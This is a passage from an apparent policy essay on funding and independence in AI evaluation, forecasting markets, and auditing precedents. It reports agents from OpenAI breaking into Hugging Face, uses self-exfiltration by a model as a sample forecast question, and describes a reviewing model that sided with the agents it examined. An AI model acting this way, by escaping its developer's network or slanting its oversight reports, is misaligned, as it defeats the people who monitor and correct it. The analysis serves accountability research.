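| Hassabis's standards body | Developers | The body | The body | Developers at first, later a condition of US deployment |
| Nguyen and colleagues' plan | Neutral funders for standards, developers for tools | An oversight body | Experts paid with neutral money | Multiyear agreements |
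| California's SB 813 | Any developer that wants an audit | The developer, from approved checkers | Checkers propose methods; the state approves the checkers | The audit contract |
| White House accord | Each developer | Each developer | The developers together | Each developer |

Koivula and Tlaie's fund does well on payment and choice but can't make developers grant access. The EU can, but it needs enough skilled people to use that access. A levy that paid for evaluators with the EU's legal powers would combine the strengths of both, though none of these proposals quite does that.

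### Capture, expertise and fees

Critics of these schemes worry that the industry would control whatever body it pays for, but money is only one route to control. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to testing models.

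Public funding wouldn't remove these ties, because a government institute would recruit from the same small group. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and it recommends a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an audit firm. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may still hold shares in the company they assess. Strict rules on these ties would make evaluators more independent but exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Disclosure seems worth requiring everywhere, since it costs almost nothing, but longer waiting periods might be better left until the field has grown.

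Governments may also know too little to judge the checkers they approve. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for checkers and doesn't require independent validation of their methods, which leaves a general state agency to decide what counts as good work. The alliance represents companies that would rather avoid audits, but its criticism is fair. Nguyen and colleagues think expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies, and suggest offering scholarships in exchange for public service, as American intelligence agencies do.

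Even good evaluators would struggle to answer some of the questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise a new body to admit that its early findings are provisional. They also recommend that it certify how a developer monitors its models over time, because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date.

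Audit costs could also protect the largest companies from competition. Desai warns that audits too expensive for smaller firms will leave gaps in the market. A flat fee would be the worst arrangement for smaller firms. If every developer had to pay $9.5 million, the minimum Koivula and Tlaie's formula would charge a top company, a firm with $190 million in capital spending would owe 5 percent of that amount. Under the formula, it would owe $95,000.

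The small firm's $95,000 would cover only a twentieth of a trial like Active Site's, so its larger rivals would pay for most of the checking. They may reasonably ask why, and one answer is that the hardest questions usually arise first with their own models. Another is that a small developer whose model falls below a risk threshold may not need an expensive trial at all.

But unequal contributions bring back the problem of control. If one company spent $100 billion and three others spent $19 billion each, the largest would provide nearly two-thirds of the fund's money. In a voluntary fund, its threat to leave would be hard to ignore, even if it had no say over who assessed its models. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The company could still lobby for a lower rate, but it would have to do so in front of a legislature, and its competitors would get the same cut.

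## The case for paying forecasters and markets

A foundation, investor or government department that wants to know whether a claim about AI will come true can pay specialists to write a precise version of it, collect predictions and rule on the outcome. Forecasting doesn't require legislation, as a levy does. It also doesn't require help or approval from whoever made the claim, whereas an evaluator can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

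The main argument for this arrangement is that people who want an answer have the best reason to pay for it. Amodei had little to gain from defining his forecast about code, and Yudkowsky didn't think he owed anyone a prediction. A company deciding how many programmers to hire had more use for a clear forecast than Amodei did. It could also hire people who write resolution criteria every week, and they would probably have noticed that Christiano and Yudkowsky hadn't said when their AI had to exist. A buyer who only wants to plan has no stake in either answer, so it has less reason to slant the wording.

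Metaculus already offers a free version of this. Anyone can report a prediction by a politician, business leader or other public figure. If a moderator approves it, Metaculus displays it next to related questions and its users' forecasts, even if the public figure objects.

Paying for a forecast doesn't produce the evidence needed to check it, though. Forecasters can predict what Anthropic will report about its code, but they have to wait for the report to find out whether they were right.

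### One question from draft to ruling

On January 18, 2020, Metaculus opened a question on when someone would build and announce the first "weakly general" AI system, roughly a single system that can pass several quite different tests. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), closes in 2200.

Metaculus can get a question written and reviewed without paying anyone. Under its current rules, any registered user can draft a question, though employees also write many. Outside authors must submit nearly finished criteria and explain why the question matters. Volunteer moderators elected by the community then review the draft, typically within a week or two.

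Forecasters mostly work for points and reputation. By late 2024, 1,581 people had made predictions on the weakly general AI question, and their median date was October 2026. Some nonprofits, companies and government agencies sponsor tournaments in which the most accurate forecasters share a cash prize. Metaculus also sells private versions of its platform and access to professional forecasters.

By mid-2026 about 1,700 people had taken part and the median date had moved 20 months later, to June 2028, even though AI models had improved enormously in the meantime. One possible reason is that the question relies on a strict Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and somebody has to organize that test. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, and in December 2024 it was closed and still waiting for a ruling. Forecasters may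 have been predicting when someone would run the tests exactly as specified, as well as when AI could pass them. A buyer who read only the median could have concluded that AI progress was slowing down.

Metaculus administrators rule a question "ambiguous" when they can't tell what happened, and "annul" it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither ruling counts toward anyone's score, so the forecasters' work goes unrewarded. Administrators can clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning, because that would be unfair to people who had forecast on the old wording.

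Metaculus warns that a question leans toward "no" if finding out that the event happened would take a lot of research. For example, a question might ask whether an AI model will secretly copy itself out of a company's network by 2028. If nobody pays for a search, an administrator will probably find no report of it and rule "no". Forecasters who expect this will lower their probabilities, so their forecasts will partly reflect the chance that anyone looks.

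Grants and fees from clients cover the administrators who make the final ruling, but nobody has paid in advance for one in 2200.

### Questions that are expensive to settle

*AI safety forecasting questions* sorts its most important questions by the kind of work they need. A forecasting tournament could estimate how much computing power the largest training run will use by a given year. Other questions would suit a think tank, an organisation that collects statistics, or a bounty for the best rough estimate. The paper separately labels questions that may be impossible to settle with reasonable effort, such as how long it will take to get from automating 15 percent of labour to automating 60 percent, or how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040.

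The list suggests paying a forecasting group for its estimates on these questions anyway. The buyer would get a careful opinion but could never score it, so they would have to rely on the group's record on other subjects.

Better wording helps less than one might hope. One question on the list is how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. Forecasters could all assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation, but each would imagine a different amount. They could instead average over every scenario, which avoids the need to define "typical" but is harder to do.

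When no published source could settle a question, the list often proposes a "resolution council", a person or panel that makes a judgment. On Chinese spending, which the government probably won't disclose, the council would give its best guess in good faith. Forecasters would be predicting the council's opinion, and the council could be wrong. Its judgment may still be good enough if people on both sides accept its members beforehand.

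Metaculus reserves its own councils for questions that could be in the top 1 percent by impact. A council needn't be very expensive. If three experts each charged $1,000 a day, two days of deliberation would cost $6,000, about a third of one percent of what Active Site's biology trial cost.

If developers can act as judges, a forecaster who wants an independent check on their claims might end up with a developer's statement as the answer. Manifold, a platform where people bet mainly with play money, has a question on general AI that can be settled in three ways. Anyone can demonstrate a suitable system, a committee of the question's author and two experts can decide by majority vote, or the system's developers can make a "confident credible statement."

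### Subsidizing a market

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. Someone who knows more than the other traders can profit, but only if there are other traders, and an obscure question about AI safety may not attract any.

A sponsor can solve this by funding an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell. The economist Robin Hanson devised a rule that limits what the sponsor can lose. On a yes/no question, the price of a "yes" share depends on how many shares of each kind traders hold:

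> price of yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Here *Y* and *N* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares, and *b* is an amount the sponsor chooses. The larger *b* is, the more traders must spend to move the price.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the price starts at 50 percent. To move it to 90 percent, a trader has to buy about 2,197 "yes" shares for $1,609. If the event happens, the shares pay $2,197 and the trader makes $588, which comes from the sponsor. If it doesn't, the sponsor keeps the $1,609. In general, moving the price from *p* to *r* earns *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens. These amounts add up over successive trades, so the sponsor's result depends only on the first and last prices.

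| Final price of "yes" | Sponsor's result if the event happens | Sponsor's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Loses $182 | Gains $223 |
| 90% | Loses $588 | Gains $1,609 |
| 99% | Loses $683 | Gains $3,912 |

The sponsor can lose at most $1,000 × ln 2, or $693. With more possible outcomes, all starting at the same price, the limit is *b* times the natural logarithm of their number. The sponsor pays $693 for each bit by which the final price improves on the starting one, and gets money back if traders make the forecast worse.

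The rule works less well for unlikely disasters. If a market puts the chance of one at 1 percent and a trader correctly believes it is 0.5 percent, the trader who moves the price to 0.5 percent would earn about $5 if the disaster doesn't happen and lose $693 if it does. The expected profit is $1.55. To raise that to $1,000, the sponsor would need a *b* of about $646,000, and could lose nearly $3 million if the disaster happened.

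Subsidies also tend to buy knowledge that people already have. Suppose a trader had to run a $1.9 million trial to answer a question that started at 50 percent. Even if the trial left no doubt, *b* would have to be about $2.7 million for the trader to break even, and someone who heard the result early could take the profit first. A sponsor who needs a trial would do better to pay for it directly.

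### Deposits and disputed rulings

Polymarket, one of the largest real-money prediction markets, requires deposits from people who propose or challenge its rulings. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the ruling stands and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket's *How Do Markets Resolve?* An objector deposits the same amount, which triggers a second proposal. If someone objects again, the question goes to holders of a digital token from UMA, the system Polymarket uses for rulings. They vote after one or two days of debate, and voting takes about two more days. The whole process takes four to six days for a disputed ruling.

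Someone who proposes a wrong outcome loses the whole $750 deposit, so risking it to earn $5 makes sense only for a person who is more than 99.3 percent sure. This discourages guessing and keeps clear cases cheap to settle. Participants dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals on UMA, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). But a trader with $100,000 at stake might risk $750 on a weak objection.

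The disputed cases can involve a lot of money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume in disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million, though volume counts every trade and so overstates how much people stood to lose.

Voters may also have their own money on the result. UMA penalizes voters who end up on the wrong side, and its designers intended that buying enough tokens to fix a vote would cost more than the fixer could gain. According to The Defiant, the Wall Street Journal found in May 2026 that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also reports that some voters had bets in the markets they were judging. The penalty gives limited protection because the vote itself determines which side was wrong, so a voter who expects the largest wallets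 to choose the wrong answer can avoid the penalty by voting with them.

Kalshi, a rival exchange, handles disputes inside the company. Its process "does not serve as an independent intermediary", according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Traders know who decides their disputes, but they have to trust a company that also wants their business.

Resolution criteria should say whether the date of an event or the date of its disclosure counts. Polymarket asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on June 1. Traders twice challenged a ruling of "no", and in the final vote about 98.6 percent of the voting power backed "no" again, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. AI questions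 could easily produce the same problem, because a developer might find a dangerous ability in December and publish the finding in January.

Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and traders argued over its terms. One wanted to know how newer models would do on the 2024 problems and saw no need to wait for the next contest. Another then checked whether people agreed on a stricter reading of the rules. The title had also changed in July 2024 from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", which could move the deadline by a year. Under the rules, an acknowledgement from either Christiano or Yudkowsky was enough for a "yes". Asking the likely loser to concede costs nothing and leaves little to dispute, but it requires an honest loser and probably low stakes.

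Carefully drafted rules can prevent a dispute. In 2026 traders bet on when Anthropic would release "Claude Mythos" to the public. The rules, as shown by the market tracker Struct, also covered any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". On June 9 the company released a Mythos-class model and called it Claude Fable 5. Without that clause, traders who had predicted the release correctly could have lost their bets because the model had a different name.

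### Which questions get written

Polymarket hosted 2.37 million markets with 1.24 billion trades between November 2022 and September 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), so questions are not scarce in general. Some of Polymarket's markets are just bets on whether the price of bitcoin will rise within an hour, which a data feed settles automatically. But a commercial exchange has little reason to offer a question that few people want to trade or that is expensive to judge.

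The AI questions that attract money tend to be about product launches and rankings. A market on whether a Claude Mythos model would come out by June 9 had a volume of $1.21 million. Another asked which company would have the top model on a public leaderboard at the end of November 2025. Its rules covered what to do if the site was down and broke ties alphabetically. Those rules make the market easy to resolve, but a safety regulator would learn very little from the result.

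Markets handle long-run questions badly because betting on them ties up money for years. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens within ten years. At 4 percent interest, 50 cents in a savings account would grow to 74 cents over that time. Unless the market also paid interest, a trader who thought the event had a 65 percent chance would do better to leave the money in the bank, so the price would stay too low.

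Metaculus uses points, which, unlike money, couldn't be earning interest elsewhere. That may be why it can attract 1,700 people to a question that could stay open until 2200. But another of its questions, on how many leading AI companies will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034, had only 18 forecasters in mid-2026.

Conditional questions are often more useful to governments. An official deciding whether to require outside audits wants to know how likely a serious accident is with the requirement and without it. Metaculus lets users link two existing questions in this way, but it annuls the forecast for whichever condition doesn't come about. If the requirement has a 5 percent chance of becoming law, forecasters who study its effects will probably never get a score for that work. The answers could also mislead the official, because a government might require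 audits when an accident already looks likely. Accidents would then be more common with the requirement than without it, even if audits prevented some of them.

Metaculus also normally rejects questions that could spread dangerous information or reward someone for causing harm, though it can make exceptions for the second kind when the public interest is clear. These rules are sensible for a public website, but they could exclude a detailed question about an AI model's ability to help with a particular weapon. A sponsor would probably have to commission that forecast privately.

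### Should donors stop paying?

In April 2026 a trader who had once ranked first on Manifold for about a year argued that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The trader estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it. The Forecasting Research Institute had received tens of millions of dollars, Metaculus was getting millions a year, and other grants had paid for tools and training.

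The trader could not find decisions that had clearly improved because of forecasting. Other causes in the movement had results to show, such as hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. The trader suspected that forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture. Kalshi and Polymarket had also raised billions from investors, so platforms hardly needed donations. If forecasts were valuable, more of the money would go directly to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for important questions.

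The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but said most of the details were confidential. One public example is the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. Its forecasters expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to explain little of the disagreement about AI's impact. These findings partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the invitation cites the tournament. Coefficient Giving has also commissioned research from the institute to guide its grants, which is close to the ideal of a buyer paying for an answer it needs.

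The reply also addressed the point about investors. Markets give people poor incentives to forecast unlikely or distant events, and they are bad at estimating a policy's effects. The institute therefore pays experts and skilled forecasters directly, including for its studies of why people disagree about AI. The gaps in commercial markets support this argument but don't justify paying for another general platform, and the trader's complaint seems right on that point.

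The institute's head disclosed at the start that the institute depends on such grants. The trader replied that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. The trader had won a mid-five-figure sum on real-money markets and would have gained status if people thought forecasting was useful, so the criticism went against the trader's own interest.

The confidential examples are hard to weigh. The institute says its funders have seen the details and judged their value, but everyone else has to take this on trust, even though the field asks others to make their claims checkable. Forecasts can also influence a decision without improving it. One commenter worried that forecasters who underestimate the danger could make a company's safety policy worse. The institute's head had already conceded that experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress,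 though they erred the other way on the biology trial.

Donors could ask for better evidence without ending the grants. Before paying for a forecast, a donor could ask the official or company that wants it to write down which decision it would inform and what probability would change that decision. If the subject were secret, the note could be sealed. The institute's head was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in the future. Opening a few dozen of these notes afterwards would help answer that question.

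## Does the payer change the finding?

Plans for pooled funding assume that a checker's findings change when the company being checked pays for the work. Under the opposite arrangement, client-pays auditing, the company chooses and pays its own checker. The best test of whether this distorts results comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

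Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the pollution audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to redesign the system and test the new version over two years. The test included all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

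The new system changed four things. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid auditors a flat $900 per audit from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

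Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the reports of both groups of auditors with independent readings. Auditors in the old system had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 percent did.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
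|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a plausible number instead of measuring.

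The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors in the new system still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but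 in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in the reports. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

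### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still picked them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors only earned more, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. Back-checks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still brought them business.

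Two other findings suggest that checking the auditors mattered a good deal. The pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call the second one tentative. If the second finding is right, the risk of getting caught can make an auditor more honest even when the client is paying.

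### Bond ratings before and after 1974

The history of credit ratings better isolates the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds provide a comparison.

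*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) looks at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase was enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

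Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, though. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) studied the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency private information about the company.

Both studies find that agencies gave more favorable ratings when issuers paid them, but they disagree about whether this was favoritism or better information. Jiang and colleagues found that the increase was concentrated partly among issuers with weaker credit. This looks like favoritism, but it could also reflect better information, since a weak company with good private news has the most to gain from sharing it. If Bonsall is right, AI evaluators that refuse developers' money could also lose some information,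 unless a law or contract guaranteed them access to it.

Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li describe an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) in which graduate business students played rating analysts. Each student rated two companies using a standard rating model. Students gave a company higher ratings if an important client of the agency had bet on its success, and lower ratings if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice an inaccurate rating.

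Students have less at stake than working analysts, but the situation is realistic. In January 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, partly for claiming that it didn't know its clients' positions when its staff knew some of them. In AI, a foundation that funds evaluators because it fears a catastrophe is a little like a client who has bet against the company. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still be paid by someone who prefers a particular finding, though this doesn't show that donors influence METR's findings.

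### Drug companies' fees

American drug companies pay for much of the review of their own products, but they can't choose a different regulator. Taxpayers alone funded these reviews until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge fees. The fee for submitting a new drug rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the change.

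Researchers disagree about whether the source of the FDA's funding affected how quickly it approved drugs. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the research. A 2003 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that every 100 additional staff shortened approval times by 3.3 months, and concluded that the number of staff mattered, not who paid for them. A 2004 study by Olson found that the drug companies' fees cut the average review time by 34 percent even after accounting for the extra resources.

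Both studies measured speed, so they can't show whether fees led the FDA to approve worse drugs. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what influences approvals besides clinical evidence, and more than half came from two research programs. Ten of the 15 mainly looked at speed. Two of the others found no link between FDA advisers' financial conflicts of interest and the agency's decisions, but advisers' personal ties are different from fees that pay the agency's staff.

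The most worrying evidence concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. The FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a serious new safety warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

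These drugs may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't capture, and an earlier article on the subject led to a dispute with FDA officials. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might also have rushed. But the industry had negotiated those deadlines in return for paying fees, and it still gets commitments from the agency before each renewal of the fees. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a recent letter in which the FDA committed to holding new kinds of meetings with companies and hiring more than 200 new staff.

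There is decent evidence that industry money changed how quickly the FDA worked, but much less that it changed what the FDA concluded. The FDA's review deadlines are still a warning for a fee-funded AI regulator, such as the standards body Hassabis proposed. If developers negotiate how long the body has to test a model, they could weaken the tests without influencing the testers.

### An investigation without a fee

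METR's standard policy is not to charge developers for assessments. Its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much influence a developer can have without paying. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR study the incident.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, June 26 to July 13. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident.

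The agreement excluded some of the most important questions. The investigators couldn't assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and a later compromise of its infrastructure were also out of scope.

Even within the scope, the investigators depended on OpenAI for evidence. They couldn't search its systems and had to request data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had far too little time to read them, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself played a small part in the incident. It made mistakes and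 often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

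OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators returned twice. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted in their second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. METR charged no fee at any point, so the findings changed because OpenAI had shown the investigators more.

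### Whether the report was independent

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their conduct might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and they say this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They don't say which ones, so readers can't tell how much these concerns changed the report.

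Critics objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could refuse access next time, stop providing credits or invite nobody. The critics also thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One critic praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. That critic wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If they didn't get it, the critic said, lawmakers should consider making investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

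Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They say OpenAI answered their questions openly, provided more data when asked and set a strong precedent by involving outsiders early. This is a reasonable defense of what the report says, and an account written by OpenAI alone would have been worse. But this defense doesn't answer the critics' main point, because an accurate report can still leave out whatever the company put off limits.

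METR still discussed wider issues outside the narrow investigation. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September on the incident and on similar risks across the industry. He could draw attention to questions the investigation had excluded, but his testimony couldn't provide the evidence that OpenAI's records would.

METR has worked under worse terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and disclosed that it had to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025). By 2026 the investigators had at least secured the right to describe their terms. METR took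 no money from developers at any point, so these improvements came from better agreements about access and publication.

### Payment, choice and access

Payment seems to distort findings most when the payer can also replace the checker. A Gujarat plant could hire a more lenient checker the following year, and Jiang and colleagues think bond issuers gained bargaining power once they started paying. Drug companies pay the FDA but can't dismiss it, and there is little evidence that their fees have corrupted its decisions. If a government could change only one thing, it would probably do better to take the choice of checker away from the company than to pay the checker itself.

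For AI, who controls access matters more than who pays or who picks the investigators. If taxpayers had bought the $400,000 of credits and a regulator had picked the investigators at random, OpenAI could still have offered two days and 285 transcripts. If OpenAI had instead paid METR a generous fee under a law that guaranteed access to all relevant records and the right to publish, readers would have had good reason to worry about the fee, but also much more evidence with which to judge the report.

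The Gujarat experiment couldn't test whether depending on a company for access changes the findings, because auditors and back-checkers could already get into the plants. An AI evaluator usually needs an invitation, and one who hopes to be invited back has some of the same incentives as an auditor who hopes to be rehired, even if the evaluator refuses a fee.

Back-checks might help here too. A second team, chosen by someone other than the developer or the first team, could repeat a random fifth of the analysis using the same transcripts. The first team would then have a reason to care about being accurate as well as about being invited back. But the developer would have to give the second team access, and at present it can refuse.

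## Who can supply the evidence most cheaply, and what a test fee reveals

OpenAI could search its own records of the Hugging Face break-in, while METR's investigators had to ask for them. A common principle in law and economics is that whoever can obtain the facts most cheaply should produce them. The developer is in that position for questions about how it trained a model or what its staff noticed during training.

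In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) applied the principle to pollution and toxic products. Manufacturers control their sites and know their products from the earliest stages. A regulator that wanted the same information would have to pay for repeated visits, and might still not get it.

The principle makes the developer responsible for only some of the evidence. A developer can easily count how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but it has no special advantage in finding out whether beginners can make a virus in a laboratory.

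Cheap access to evidence also doesn't give anyone a reason to look for it. Wagner, drawing on work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, explains why manufacturers often prefer not to know whether their products are safe. Safety research is expensive and rarely proves a product harmless. Buyers can't easily check a reassuring result, so it wins few sales, while a worrying result can bring lawsuits and new rules.

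In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control linked toxic shock syndrome to tampons and asked the manufacturers for their safety research. It received almost none. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints since 1975, but had never studied whether tampons could cause infections. Government researchers then found the cause within about four weeks. The manufacturers may have been able to investigate most cheaply, but they hadn't done so.

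### Two laws on chemicals

When nobody had data on a chemical's safety, American and European law long favored opposite sides. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, chemicals already in use could stay on the market untested, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify any restriction. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that it was the "least burdensome" way to protect people. In the six years after the ruling, the EPA started no new actions under the same part of the law.

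A company that tested an old chemical could therefore only make trouble for itself. By 1984, according to figures Wagner cites, more than 38,000 substances, about 80 percent of the toxic substances in commerce, had no toxicity tests. In the late 1990s, the industry's trade association estimated that a third of the highest-volume chemicals lacked basic safety data. The EPA estimated about half, and an environmental group estimated 71 percent.

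The EU reversed the rule in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, which has an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger volumes require more tests. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it together and must share the results of animal tests, so they can split the cost.

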